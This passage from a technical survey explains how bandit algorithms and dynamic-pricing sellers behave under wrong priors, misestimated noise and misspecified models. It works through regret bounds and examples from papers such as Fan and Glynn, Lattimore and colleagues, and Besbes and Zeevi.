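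Cai and colleagues explain how the reassuring and alarming results can both hold. The classical guarantees fix a problem and let the number of rounds grow, so the data eventually outweigh the prior. The worst-case results allow a harder problem at each longer horizon, with less prior probability on the true model. Cai and colleagues cite a bound by Liu and Li of order √(T/ρ), where ρ is the prior probability of the true model. Ignoring constants, this bound is larger than T until T reaches 1/ρ. For message D, 1/ρ is a million visitors, which is also the average wait before anyone sees the message.

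Cai and colleagues' own bound grows more slowly with the horizon than Simchowitz and colleagues' bound. It uses Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure the error in the prior. When the actions are independent, the error adds at most the square root of half the total divergence to the regret of each round. Suppose a situation has a true probability of one in 1,000 and the system gives it one in a million. The total-variation distance is about 0.001 and the divergence is about 0.006. The extra loss is then at most about 2.7 units over 50 rounds and 54 over 1,000, compared with 5 and 2,000 under Simchowitz and colleagues' bound. However, if the system gives the situation no probability at all, the divergence is infinite and Cai and colleagues' bound is useless, while the total-variation distance hardly changes.

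### Rare, very large losses

Noise can cause large regret even when the system's assumptions about it are right. *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* (Fan and Glynn, 2023) studies rules that reach the Lai–Robbins minimum for expected regret, such as Thompson sampling and KL-UCB, a version of UCB that fits its margins to the assumed reward distribution. For normal rewards and most other continuous ones, the chance that such a rule's regret exceeds x falls only in proportion to 1/x, up to slowly varying factors.

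In the Gaussian example with a gap of 0.1 and a million rounds, regret is typically around 276, and Fan and Glynn's earlier work gives a standard deviation of about 105 for ordinary variation around that value. A normal distribution with those values would make a regret of 1,000 practically impossible. With a 1/x tail, the chance of regret above 1,000 is on the order of one in 1,000, and the chance of regret above 10,000 is on the order of one in 10,000. If the tail were exactly 1/x, regrets between 1,000 and 10,000 would add as much to the average as those between 10,000 and 100,000. Measures that weight large losses more heavily therefore look much worse than the average. For example, the mean squared regret grows roughly in proportion to T or faster, while the mean grows only with ln T.

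The usual cause is bad luck with the best action near the start. Suppose the best action has a true average of μ₁ and the other has μ₂, but after n uses the best action's observed average is only m. A UCB rule that assumes a variance of σ² will neglect the best action until round T if

$$m + \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2 \ln T}{n}} < \mu_2$$

This requires n to be at least 2σ² ln T/(μ₂ − m)², which is a small number when m is very low. If the true variance is σ₀², the chance of such a low average after n uses is about exp(−n(μ₁ − m)²/(2σ₀²)). Substituting the smallest possible n gives

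$$T^{-\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma_0^2}\left(\frac{\mu_1-m}{\mu_2-m}\right)^2}$$

When m is far below both true averages, the squared ratio is close to 1. With the right variance, the chance of neglecting the best action for almost the whole run is therefore about 1/T. Overrating the worse action for that long would require unusually high rewards over a large share of the T rounds, and the chance of that falls exponentially with T. Fan and Glynn confirmed this asymmetry by showing that when regret is large, the observed averages of the inferior actions are still close to their true values.

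Yes-or-no rewards are somewhat safer because an observed average can't fall below zero. For messages A and B, with rates of 5% and 6%, the worst start is an unbroken run of refusals for B. A run of about 225 would keep B's KL-UCB score below 5% until visitor 100,000, and the chance of that is just under one in a million. Fan and Glynn's formula gives a tail of about x^(−1.2) for these two rates. The exponent gets closer to −1 as the gap between the rates shrinks.

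### When the noise assumptions are wrong

The power of T in the last formula also shows what happens when the assumed variance is wrong. The tail exponent becomes

$$-\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma_0^2}$$

If the system assumes a variance of 1 and the true variance is 2, the exponent is −1/2, so the system has a chance of about 1/√T of using the worse action in a fixed share of T rounds. Its expected regret therefore grows roughly like √T instead of ln T. Fan and Glynn proved this result for KL-UCB and report that it also holds for Thompson sampling with normal priors and rewards.

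Even the slightest underestimate of the variance replaces logarithmic growth with a power of T in the limit, but a small error takes a very long time to matter. If the system assumes a variance of 1 and the true variance is 1.1, the power is only T^0.09, which is less than 4 at a million rounds, while the logarithmic term is about 2,763 uses of the worse action. If the true variance is 2, √T overtakes the logarithmic term at about ten million rounds. If the true variance is 4, so that the standard deviation is twice what the system assumes, the power is T^(3/4), or about 32,000 uses of the worse action in a million rounds. These comparisons leave out constants, but they suggest that the danger comes from large errors and long runs.

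Fan and Glynn simulated KL-UCB with two actions whose rewards were normally distributed with means of 0.1 and 0. The algorithm assumed a variance of 1, while they raised the true variance from 1 to 4 in steps of 0.5. They counted a run as a failure if the algorithm used the worse action in at least 80% of rounds. The failure probability fell roughly as a power of the number of rounds, and the exponents approached the predicted values, including −1/4 for a variance of 4. Taken at face value, that exponent means a one-in-ten chance of failure over 10,000 rounds, compared with one in 10,000 when the assumed variance is right.

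Correlated rewards have the same effect, even when the system has the right variance for each single reward. Suppose each reward from an action carries over a fraction β of the previous reward's deviation from the average. The average of many such rewards varies as much as if they were independent with a variance (1+β)/(1−β) times larger. The tail exponent is then

$$-\frac{1-\beta}{1+\beta}$$

so a β of 1/3 does as much damage as a true variance of twice the assumed one. Fan and Glynn proved only that the tail is at least this heavy, but in simulations with β from 0 to 0.9 it came close to the formula.

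They also worked out exponents for yes-or-no rewards in which successes tend to follow successes. In the table, the better action succeeds 80% of the time overall, and the other action succeeds 70% of the time. The last column follows from the exponents.

| Chance of success after a failure | Chance of success after a success | Tail exponent | Rough growth of expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% (independent) | −1.34 | ln T |
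| 70% | 82.5% | −1.00 | borderline |
| 60% | 85% | −0.76 | T^0.24 |
| 50% | 87.5% | −0.58 | T^0.42 |

These examples simplify how a real service behaves. Fan and Glynn assume that the rewards of different actions are independent and that an action's reward sequence advances only when the system uses that action. In a real service, a news story that makes all of Tuesday's visitors more generous affects the results of both messages, and the effect fades whichever message the service shows. The exponents therefore don't carry over directly, but a few bad days that coincide with B's first showings could still do the same kind of damage.

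### Extra exploration as insurance

Fan and Glynn propose exploring more than the theory for a correct model requires. They divide the Kullback–Leibler divergence in KL-UCB by 1+b, for some b > 0. With normal rewards, this is the same as assuming a variance 1+b times larger, which widens the margins by a factor of √(1+b). The rule then tries inferior actions about 1+b times as often, and the tail exponent improves from −1 to −(1+b).

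Expected regret becomes 1+b times higher. In the example with a gap of 0.1 and a million rounds, setting b = 1 raises the typical regret from 276 to about 553. In return, the tail of the regret distribution falls like 1/x² if the assumed variance is right, and expected regret stays logarithmic if the true variance is at most twice the assumed one. If the true variance is higher still, regret again grows as a power of T, so the operator still has to judge how wrong the noise model might be. Fan and Glynn proved that any rule with a tail exponent of −(1+b) or lower on every problem must have an expected regret at least 1+b times the Lai–Robbins minimum.

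In simulations of 7,000 rounds with b set to 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, the exponents were close to −1, −1.25, −1.5 and −1.75, as predicted. There is no proof that the remedy works for correlated normal rewards, but it worked in simulations of 10,000 rounds with β up to 0.45. At β = 0.45, the rule needed about 2.9 times the usual exploration to bring the exponent to roughly −1.1.

This counts in favor of UCB1, whose wide margins made its regret bound so poor for the two messages. Its formula is the one KL-UCB would use for normal rewards with a variance of 1, but rewards between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 1/4. UCB1 therefore allows for at least four times the actual variance, and Fan and Glynn's results imply a tail exponent of −4 or better when rewards are independent. An operator who narrows the margins to reduce average regret gives up some of this protection against very large regret.

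### Rules with lighter tails

A tail is light if the chance of linear regret falls exponentially in some power of T, so a tail that falls like x^(−2) or x^(−4) is still heavy. *A Simple and Optimal Policy Design with Safety against Heavy-Tailed Risk* (2022) proves that no rule can have a light tail if it meets Lai and Robbins's condition that regret grow more slowly than every positive power of T on every problem. Changing only the formula for the margin can give a rule both a light tail and the best worst-case regret, of order √T.

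Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2023), in *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits*, analysed this tradeoff. Suppose the operator accepts regret of order T^β on each fixed problem, where β is now a chosen power between 0 and 1, not a correlation. If the rule knows the horizon in advance, the chance of a very large loss can then fall roughly like exp(−T^β), and no rule can do better. With β = 1/2 and a million rounds, the chance of such a loss is negligible, but ordinary regret is of order 1,000, compared with 14 if it grew like ln T, ignoring constants in both cases. That increase is large for an operator who runs many small experiments and cares about the total, but it may be acceptable for one who runs a single large experiment.

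Simchi-Levi and colleagues' rule doesn't require the noise level of the rewards as an input, although knowing it improves the constants. They also extended the rule to rewards with a shared baseline that changes from round to round, such as when everyone in Tuesday's audience is in a good mood. This model is closer to a live service than one where rewards are correlated within each action separately.

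All of these results assume that extreme rewards are rare, as in a normal distribution. This isn't true of some rewards, such as financial returns, where a few huge values can dominate the average. Rules designed for such rewards typically set their margins using two numbers, ε and u, that describe how extreme the rewards can get. *$(\epsilon, u)$-Adaptive Regret Minimization in Heavy-Tailed Bandits* (2023) studies how a rule could adapt when the operator doesn't know either number, under an additional assumption about the reward distribution.

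## When no model in the class fits the true response

A bad prior or a wrong noise level can keep a system from trying the best action, but enough data on every action would correct the mistake because the model class still contains the true response function. If the model class leaves out that function, the system may prefer the wrong action even with unlimited data on every action.

Suppose a service can send each customer one reminder or two, and its model assumes that the acceptance rate is θ times the number of reminders, with θ the only unknown. In fact, 6% of customers accept after one reminder and only 5% after two, because the second one annoys people. If the service always sends two, its estimate of θ settles at 2.5%. If it always sends one, the estimate settles at 6%. Any mixture gives a value in between. Since all these estimates are positive, the model always predicts that two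 reminders work better.

The linear UCB rule does no better, because its margin is also proportional to the number of reminders. The score for two reminders is always twice the score for one, so the rule never sends just one. It loses one acceptance per hundred customers for as long as it runs. *Misspecified Linear Bandits* (Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan, 2017) proves that OFUL, a standard linear UCB rule, can have linear regret on a problem this small, with two actions and a single feature, which equals 1 for one action and 2 for the other.

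### Measuring the error of the closest model

The usual measure of how wrong a class is looks at its best member. The class has *uniform misspecification* ε if it contains some function f with

$$|f(a) - \mu(a)| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every action } a$$

In the reminder example, the best choice of θ is about 3.7%. It predicts acceptance rates of 3.7% and 7.3%, each off by 2.3 percentage points, so ε is about 0.023. A system that fits its model to data may not find this f, because the fit depends on how often the system has taken each action.

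With only two actions, the service could drop the model and use UCB1, which would soon identify one reminder as the better choice. This is impractical when there are too many actions to try each one. *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) cites a lower bound by Bogunovic and Krause showing that regret of order εT is then unavoidable in the worst case.

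### Why the number of features multiplies the error

The lasting loss can be much larger than ε. *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL with a Generative Model* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) works out how much larger for linear models with d features.

Suppose d = 100 and ε = 0.01. The service tests 100 actions, each with a different feature equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. It then predicts the reward of an untested action whose 100 features all equal 0.1. The prediction is one tenth of the sum of the 100 observed rewards. If every observed reward is 0.01 higher than the best linear model predicts, the prediction is too high by 0.1 × 100 × 0.01 = 0.1, or ten times ε. If the errors had random signs, they would mostly cancel, and the prediction would typically be off by only about 0.01. The worst-case prediction error occurs when all the errors have the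 same sign, and it grows as √d.

With other features, a badly chosen set of test actions could magnify the error far more. Lattimore and colleagues prevent this with an *optimal design*, a choice of which actions to test and how often. Let ρ(a) be the share of tests that action a gets, and let G be the sum of ρ(a)aaᵀ over all actions. The design makes the largest value of bᵀG⁻¹b, over all actions b, as small as possible. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that this smallest value is exactly d. The least-squares prediction for b is a weighted sum of the observed rewards, and the sizes of the weights satisfy

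$$\sum_a \rho(a)\,\left|b^{\top}G^{-1}a\right| \le \sqrt{b^{\top}G^{-1}b} \le \sqrt{d}$$

An error of at most ε in each observation therefore adds at most ε√d to any prediction. A nearly optimal design increases this bound by a factor of √2 but requires testing at most about 627 actions when d = 100, even if there are a million to choose from.

To turn this into a bandit rule, Lattimore and colleagues use *phased elimination*:

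1. Compute a nearly optimal design for the actions still in use.
2. Take those actions in the proportions that the design sets, and fit a linear model to the results of this phase.
3. Drop every action whose predicted reward is below the highest prediction by more than a margin for noise.
4. Roughly double the length of the phase and start again.

Up to logarithmic factors, the regret when there are very many actions is at most of order

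$$d\sqrt{T} + \varepsilon\sqrt{d}\,T$$

The first term is the usual loss from learning, and its average per round goes to zero. The second is a constant loss per round. With d = 100 and ε = 0.01, the two terms are equal at a million rounds. At 100 million rounds, the loss from learning has fallen to about 0.01 per round, but the loss from the wrong model is still of order 0.1, ten times the model's error. These figures leave out constants. For the simpler case of testing a design once without noise and then choosing the action with the highest prediction, Lattimore and colleagues' explicit bound on the loss is 2ε(1 + √(2d)), or about 0.30.

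Ordinary prediction tasks don't have this problem. If a program learns from randomly chosen actions and then predicts the rewards of other actions chosen the same way, its mean squared error after n examples is of order d/n + ε², and no factor of d multiplies ε. A bandit rule instead picks the action with the highest predicted reward, so it tends to choose actions that the model overrates.

Adding features can therefore make the guarantee worse. If going from 25 features to 100 reduces ε from 0.015 to 0.01, ε√d rises from 0.075 to 0.1. Maran and Szepesvári (2026) note in *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization* that a more complex model may perform worse for this reason, even with unlimited data and no overfitting.

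### When the loss is unavoidable

Lattimore and colleagues also constructed problems on which every rule does badly. Each action has a feature vector of length 1, and any two of these vectors are nearly at right angles. One action has a reward of δ and the rest have a reward of zero. A linear model whose weights are δ times the good action's features predicts δ for that action and nearly zero for the others. If the vectors are close enough to right angles, the model is off by at most ε. But a reward of zero from one action gives no information about which of the others is good, so a rule has to try them one by one.

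With k actions, this gives a regret of at least

$$\varepsilon \cdot \min\left(T, \frac{k-1}{2}\right)\sqrt{\frac{d-1}{8\ln k}}$$

This lower bound matches the upper bound up to logarithmic factors, provided there are about as many actions as rounds. With fewer actions, the search finishes before the rounds run out, and the loss stops. The logarithm also makes a big difference in practice. With 100 features and a million actions, the lower bound is only about 0.95ε per round for the first 500,000 rounds, so it doesn't prove that a loss of 0.1 ever happens when ε = 0.01. With 10,000 features, it would be about 9.5ε, compared with 100ε for ε√d.

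Ghosh and colleagues proved a related result for a model that is right about every action except one. Suppose there are 1,000 actions with 10 features each, the best action is far better than the others, and the run lasts a million rounds. A rule with regret of about d√T can try the 999 inferior actions only about 10,000 times in total, so at least one of them gets about ten tries or fewer. Now suppose the true reward of that action is so much higher than the model predicts from its features that it is actually the best. With so few observations of it, the rule has a fixed chance of missing the change and choosing as before. If the number of actions grows in proportion to √T, this chance doesn't go to zero, and expected regret is linear.

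The result applies to any rule that achieves regret of order d√T on every truly linear problem. Such a rule learns quickly because it uses features to rule out most actions without trying them, which also prevents it from detecting an action whose reward does not fit the linear model.

### Testing for linearity

Ghosh and colleagues proposed testing the linear model before relying on it. Their rule tries each of d + 1 actions the same number of times, fits a linear model to d of them, and uses it to predict the reward of the remaining one. If the plausible range for the prediction overlaps the plausible range for that action's average reward, the rule uses OFUL for the rest of the run. Otherwise it ignores the features and uses ordinary UCB, with regret of order √(NT) for N actions.

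One test of this rule used Yahoo search data grouped into 500 clusters as actions, with 50 features each and ratings from 0 to 4. The average rating was 1.13, and a linear model was off by 0.15 on average and by 0.67 at worst. With 70 tries per sampled action, which took 3,570 rounds, the rule detected the error and switched to UCB. With 10 tries per sampled action, it missed the error, used OFUL, and had high regret.

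The guarantee holds only if the errors are large and so widespread that almost any choice of d + 1 actions reveals them. If only one of the 500 actions does not fit the model, a random selection of 51 includes it about one time in ten. The test also runs only once, so a model that passes by mistake stays in use, and the bound on expected regret includes a small term proportional to T.

### Adapting to an unknown error

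Phased elimination can be run without knowing ε in advance, though knowing it would remove a logarithmic factor from the lasting loss. But it assumes the same list of actions in every round, and that assumption fails when the features change with each visitor. Services with changing features usually use linear UCB, but Lattimore and colleagues gave an example where it fails badly.

In the first half of the run, the system has only one action in each round. The features are so small that an error of ε outweighs their true effect and reverses its sign, so the system learns both weights with the wrong sign. In the second half, it chooses between an action worth 0.5 and one worth 0. The features of the better action are now large, but with the wrong weights its predicted reward is close to −0.5. If the run is long enough, the confidence margin is too small to make up the difference, and the system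 takes the worse action in every remaining round. With a smaller ε, the run has to be longer for this to happen, but the loss is still 0.5 per round.

To remedy this, Lattimore and colleagues add a further margin to each action's score, equal to the most that errors of size ε in the past data could have shifted its prediction. The operator has to supply ε. If it is too small, the same failure can occur, and if it is too large, the system explores more than it needs to.

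*Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits* (Foster, Gentile and colleagues, 2021) gave the first algorithm to achieve regret of order d√T + ε√d·T, up to logarithmic factors, without knowing ε, for linear models with changing features and infinitely many actions. The algorithm relies on an online regression method, which predicts each reward before observing it and then updates its model. Qin and Zhang also extend their own method, which refits its model only a few times, to misspecified models. The loss from misspecification remains, but adapting to ε keeps it in proportion to the true error of the model class.

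### When a wrong model does little harm

Uniform misspecification weights every action and visitor equally. If a model is exactly right for 99% of visitors and off by 0.2 for the other 1%, ε is 0.2, although the average error is only 0.002. Liu and colleagues describe alternative definitions that average the error over visitors and actions. These give tighter regret bounds but still allow a constant loss per round. The operator may accept a small average loss, but that loss may fall entirely on the same few visitors.

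A small average error also depends on how the system fits its model. *Sign Betting for Misspecified Regression* (2026) shows that least squares can select a model whose average error is many times that of the best model in the class. Suppose one model is right for 99% of visitors and off by 1 for the rest, while another is off by 0.09 for everybody. The average errors are 0.01 and 0.09, but the mean squared errors are 0.01 and 0.0081, so least squares selects the second model, even though its average error is nine times as large.

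What matters most for regret is whether the model is accurate near the best action. Liu, Yin and Wang (2023), in *No-Regret Linear Bandits beyond Realizability*, expressed this as *gap-adjusted misspecification*:

$$|f(a) - \mu(a)| \le \rho\,\bigl(\mu^{*} - \mu(a)\bigr), \qquad 0 \le \rho < 1$$

The constant ρ limits the model's error on action a to at most a fraction ρ of the gap between a and the best action. Suppose the best message has an acceptance rate of 10% and ρ is 0.5. The model may be off by up to 3 percentage points for a message with a rate of 4%, by up to half a point for one with a rate of 9%, and not at all for the best message. Because ρ is less than 1, the prediction for every inferior message stays below 10%, so the model still ranks the best message first.

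The condition also keeps the loss from persisting. The true loss from choosing an action is at most the loss under f plus ρ times the true loss, so the true loss is at most 1/(1−ρ) times the loss under f. As the system learns f, both losses go to zero.

Liu and colleagues used this argument to prove regret of order √T for the standard linear UCB rule when ρ is below roughly 1/(8d√(ln T)). They point out that 1/√(ln T) is still about 0.19 after a trillion rounds, and conclude that the rule tolerates a constant level of error in most practical cases. But the condition also divides by 8d, so with 10 features and a trillion rounds it allows a ρ of only about 0.002. For the message with a rate of 4%, the model could then be off by only about 0.01 percentage points. The 2025 paper by Liu, Qiao and colleagues improved on this with a version of phased elimination that allows a ρ of order 1/√d for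 any number of rounds, which is about 0.3 for 10 features if constant factors are ignored.

A model can be far more wrong than this and still cause no lasting loss. Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Bad Values but Good Behavior*, give an example with two actions whose rewards are 20 and 18. The model has a single unknown, θ, and predicts 3θ for the better action and θ for the other. Fitting only the better action gives θ = 6.7, and fitting only the other gives θ = 18. Every least-squares fit to a mixture of the two lies in between, so the better action always has the higher prediction and a greedy choice is always right. This holds even though the θ that minimizes the larger of the two errors still leaves both predictions off by 8.5, more than four times the gap between the rewards.

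The reminder example shows that the size of a model's error is a poor guide to whether its recommendation is right. If the acceptance rates were 5% for one reminder and 6% for two, the proportional model would still be wrong, with an ε of about 0.013, but it would recommend the right number of reminders. When the rates are 6% for one and 5% for two, the same model permanently recommends the wrong number.

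Banerjee and Gopalan turned this into a general condition for linear models. For any d actions with linearly independent features, one set of weights fits their true rewards exactly. The condition is that, for every such choice of d actions, these weights predict the highest reward for the truly best of all the actions. Every least-squares fit to noiseless data then does the same, whatever mixture of actions the data contains. Under this condition, the standard versions of linear UCB and of an ε-greedy rule that explores with probability 1/√t in round t both have regret of order √T.

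### Sharper bounds for kernel models

A kernel model predicts the reward of an action from the results of similar actions, without needing a fixed list of features. A function called the *kernel* measures similarity. Kernel models suit continuous choices, such as the time of day for a reminder. The *maximum information gain*, γ, replaces d. It measures how much T observations can reveal about the response function, and it grows with T.

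Bogunovic and Krause had proved a regret bound of order γ√T + ε√γ·T for these models. Maran and Szepesvári reduced it to

$$\sqrt{\gamma T} + \varepsilon T$$

again up to logarithmic factors. For example, with two continuous settings and a common type of kernel (a Matérn kernel with smoothness 1.5), γ is about 250 at a million rounds. The older bound multiplies ε by about 16, and the new one leaves it as it is. With ε = 0.01, the lasting part of the bound falls from about 0.16 per round to 0.01.

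The algorithm starts with one model for the whole range of actions. Once it has enough data in a region, it splits that region into smaller ones and fits a separate model in each. This prevents errors in one region from distorting predictions in another, whereas the errors of the 100 tested actions added up in a single prediction. The proof requires the response function to become simpler quickly enough as the regions shrink, which holds for Matérn kernels. The algorithm also needs to know ε in advance.

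Similar improvements are possible when the data is collected at random beforehand. For some kernels, the factor that multiplies ε then grows only logarithmically as the model becomes more flexible. But kernels can also be constructed for which it grows much faster, like the √d in the linear case.

### What an operator can test

ε can never be measured directly from the data, because it is the largest error over all actions, including those nobody has tried. Measuring an acceptance rate near 5% to within one percentage point takes about 1,900 visitors. Doing this for 1,000 actions would take 1.9 million visitors, and the service would then have little need for a model because it would have measured each action's rate directly.

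However, the operator can calculate from the features alone how much a set of tests could magnify the error. Lattimore and colleagues define a factor λ as the largest change in any action's prediction when the predictions for the tested actions change by at most one unit. Any linear model that fits the true rewards of the tested actions to within ε is within ε(1 + 2λ) of the truth for every action. In the earlier example with 100 tested actions, λ is 10, so an ε of 0.01 could become an error of up to 0.21. A very large λ means the tests cover some action's features poorly, and the operator can lower it by testing more actions before the system goes live.

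Ghosh and colleagues fit a model to some actions and predict the rewards of the others, which gives direct evidence of error. Passing this test shows only that any error on the tested actions was too small to detect with the available data, as with the Yahoo model at 10 tries per action.

The operator can also refit the model to different subsets of the tested actions and check whether the same action always ranks first. Banerjee and Gopalan's condition covers every subset of d actions. With 500 actions and 50 features there are about 10⁶⁹ such subsets, so the operator can check only a sample. If the top action changes from one subset to another, the model's ranking depends on which data it is fitted to.

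Agreement between subsets isn't enough. In the reminder example, a model fitted to either action wrongly ranks two reminders first. Comparing the actual acceptance rates would reveal the mistake, and 5,000 randomly chosen customers per option would nearly always be enough, as with messages A and B. With thousands of actions, the operator can compare the model's top-ranked action with only a few of the others, and a single good action that the model ranks too low will probably not be among them.

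## Pricing with a wrong demand model

A seller who can charge any price in a range can't test them all, unlike the reminder service, which had only two options. The seller usually relies instead on a *demand curve*, a model of how many people buy at each price. If the curve is wrong, the seller charges the wrong price and gets new evidence about the curve only from sales at that price.

### A correct model that stops learning

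A seller can get stuck at a wrong price even when one of its candidate demand curves is right. *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) studies a seller who offers a price to each customer in turn and knows that the chance of a sale at price p is either 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p. The best price is about 0.78 under the first curve and 1.33 under the second. The seller is *myopic*, or greedy, meaning that it always charges the price with the highest expected revenue from the next customer, given its current probabilities for the two curves.

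The curves cross at a price of 1, where both predict a 50% chance of a sale, so a customer's decision at that price doesn't help the seller tell which curve is true. If the seller gives the second curve a probability of two thirds, the myopic price is exactly 1. The seller therefore charges 1 forever, and its probabilities never change. It earns an average of 0.5 per customer, which is 8% below the best possible revenue if the first curve is true and 6% below if the second is.

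Sellers who start with other beliefs can get stuck at the same point. Harrison and colleagues proved that the seller's probability for the second curve can approach two thirds but never cross it. If the second curve is true, a seller who starts at 50% always gets stuck, because the probability would have to pass two thirds to approach 100%. If the first curve is true, the seller gets stuck half the time. In simulations, the average loss after 500 customers was about what an ideal seller would earn from 27 of them, and it was still growing at a steady rate.

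Economists call this *incomplete learning*. Harrison and colleagues trace the idea to Rothschild, who showed in 1974 that a seller with a finite list of prices may never learn its demand curve, even if it follows the optimal policy. McLennan extended the result in 1984 to sellers who can choose any price in a range. In both cases the seller values future revenue less than present revenue, so at some point another experiment is no longer worth its cost. *Dynamic Pricing under Finite Space Demand Uncertainty* (2012) points out that such a policy is optimal only on average over the markets that the prior allows, which is of little use to a seller who faces just one of them.

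With two candidate curves, either of two simple rules limits the seller's losses. If the seller keeps its price at least 0.2 away from 1, its total loss levels off at the revenue from about seven customers. If it instead charges 0.5 whenever the probability it assigns to one of the curves is within 0.3 of two thirds, it loses the revenue from about four customers over a run of 2,000 customers. Both rules require knowing where the curves cross. Harrison and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the first rule to many candidate curves, but thought the second could become a general rule of experimenting whenever learning slows down.

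### When the data agree with a wrong model

If none of the candidate curves is right, the seller can also come to rest at a price where its sales match its predictions. A *Berk–Nash equilibrium* is a combination of an action and a set of beliefs that satisfies two conditions:

- The action is the best one under those beliefs.
- The beliefs give positive probability only to the models that come closest, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, to the data that this action produces.

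In *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, Dai, Chen and Qian (2026) credit the concept to Esponda and Pouzo (2016). The seller stuck at a price of 1 is in such an equilibrium, because both curves fit its data equally well.

Suppose another seller assumes that each extra dollar in price reduces sales by one unit per round. It expects to sell ω − p units at price p, and only ω is unknown. Actual sales average 12.5 − 1.5p. At a price of 5, the seller sells 5 units on average and concludes that ω is 10. Under its model, the best price is ω/2, which is also 5, so it has no reason to change the price. The model predicts average sales correctly at the only price the seller uses. But the best price is actually about 4.17, and the seller earns an average of 25 per round when it could earn 26.04.

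Learning may never settle at the stopping points that the definition identifies. According to Dai and colleagues, Nyarko showed in 1991 that a monopolist with a wrong demand model can cycle between prices forever.

### Thompson sampling over two wrong models

Dai and colleagues worked out what Thompson sampling does when a seller has only two candidate models and both may be wrong. Suppose the seller still assumes a slope of 1 but considers only two intercepts, 12 and 8. The best price is 6 under the high model and 4 under the low model, so the seller draws one of the models each round and charges its best price.

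Dai and colleagues follow the *log-odds*, the logarithm of the high model's probability divided by the low model's. When sales vary normally around their average with a variance of 1, the expected change in the log-odds after one round at price p is

$$\Delta_p = (\omega_H-\omega_L)\bigl(\omega^{*}-\bar{\omega}+(\hat{\beta}-\beta)\,p\bigr)$$

Here ω_H and ω_L are the candidate intercepts, ω̄ is their average, and ω* is the true intercept. The seller assumes a slope of β̂, and the true slope is β. The first factor is the gap between the two models' predictions, which is the same at every price. The second is true average sales minus the midpoint of the two predictions. If the second factor is positive, true average sales are closer to the high model's prediction, and the seller's belief tends to move towards that model. This expected change is called the *drift*.

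| True average sales | Drift at price 6 | Drift at price 4 | Revenue at 6 | Revenue at 4 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 − 1.5p | −2 | +2 | 21 | 26 | alternates forever |
| 7.5 − 0.5p | +2 | −2 | 27 | 22 | locks in at 6 or at 4 |
| 14 − 1.5p | +4 | +8 | 30 | 32 | settles on 6 |

In the first row, customers are more sensitive to price than the seller assumes. At a price of 6, the high and low models predict sales of 6 and 2, and the true average is 3.5, which is closer to the low model. At a price of 4, they predict 8 and 4, and the true average is 6.5, which is closer to the high model. Each price therefore produces evidence for the model that recommends the other price. If the seller starts at even odds, charges 6 and sells 3.5 units, the high model's probability drops to 12%. The seller will then probably charge 4, and selling 6.5 units would bring the probability back to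 50%.

This cycle continues however much data the seller collects. Because the two drifts are equal and opposite, they cancel only if the seller charges each price half the time. The seller earns 23.5 per round on average, 2.5 less than if it always charged 4. Demand is stable, but an analyst who saw only the price record might conclude that it kept changing.

In the second row, customers are less sensitive to price than the seller assumes, and each price produces evidence for the model that recommends it. After 20 rounds at a price of 4, the log-odds have fallen by 40 on average, and the chance of drawing the high model is far below one in a quadrillion. Among sellers who start at even odds, half lock in at 4 and earn 22 per round, while the other half earn 27 at the better of the two prices. The average loss relative to that better price is again 2.5. Sellers in both groups miss the best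 price, 7.5, which would earn about 28.1, because neither model recommends it.

In the third row, the high model fits better at both prices, so the seller's belief converges to it. Dai and colleagues' summary of losses lists zero regret for this case, but that is correct only if the better-fitting model also recommends the better price. Here, the high model exactly predicts sales at a price of 4 but recommends charging 6, which earns 2 less per round than charging 4.

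Alternation and lock-in each occur only when the true intercept falls in a fairly narrow range for a given slope. With a true slope of 1.5, the seller alternates only if the intercept is between 12 and 13. With a true slope of 0.5, it can lock in at either price only if the intercept is between 7 and 8. Outside those ranges, one model fits better at both prices. With more than two models, the seller is also less likely to keep alternating among all of them. Dai and colleagues calculate that if the drifts are random and symmetric around zero, they can balance with probability 2^(1−M) for M models, or about one in 500 for ten models. The seller will more often narrow its list to one model, or to a few that it keeps alternating between.

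Random price tests don't necessarily solve the problem. Suppose the seller in the second row uses ε-greedy with ε = 10%, so that it charges 6 in 5% of rounds while it believes the low model. The drift is then 0.95 × (−2) + 0.05 × 2 = −1.8, and the seller becomes more and more certain of the low model. It has useful data from both prices but uses them only to choose between two wrong curves. If it compared average revenue instead, about 20 rounds at each price would nearly always show that 6 earns more.

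The loss from a wrong demand model may be modest. In *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, Dai (2025) simulated Thompson sampling that assumed a quadratic revenue curve when the true curve had a kink or a dip at its peak. The estimates didn't settle on a single value, and the average loss per round stayed roughly constant. Dai still considered performance fairly robust compared with when the model was correct.

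### Why a wrong straight line can find the right price

A wrong model can also do much better than this. Besbes and Zeevi (2015), in *On the (Surprising) Sufficiency of Linear Models for Dynamic Pricing*, studied a seller who fits a straight line to a demand curve that isn't straight. The seller works in stages:

1. Charge the current best guess, p, for a number of rounds, and a slightly different price, p + δ, for the same number.
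2. Fit a line to the sales from this stage, estimating both its intercept and its slope.
3. Move to the price that the line recommends, and start a longer stage with a smaller δ.

Suppose average sales are e^(−0.5p), for which the best price is 2, and the seller starts at 4.5. A line fitted to sales at two prices near 4.5 closely matches the true curve's height and slope there. The best price according to that line is about 3.25. Repeating the process from each new price gives about 2.63, 2.31 and 2.16, so each stage halves the remaining distance to the best price.

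In general, if λ(p) is the true demand curve and r(p) = pλ(p) is the true revenue, the next price is approximately

$$p + \frac{r'(p)}{2\,|\lambda'(p)|}$$

when noise is negligible. The seller raises its price if true revenue is rising at p and lowers it if revenue is falling, so it can come to rest only where revenue is at its peak. The line may be badly wrong at distant prices. It only has to match the height and slope of the true curve at the current price, because those determine whether a small increase would raise revenue.

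Besbes and Zeevi proved that regret is at most of order (log T)²√T. Even when demand really is linear, no rule can guarantee a lower order than √T, so using the wrong curve adds at most a logarithmic factor. The result requires that extreme noise is rare, that revenue has a single peak within the allowed range, and that

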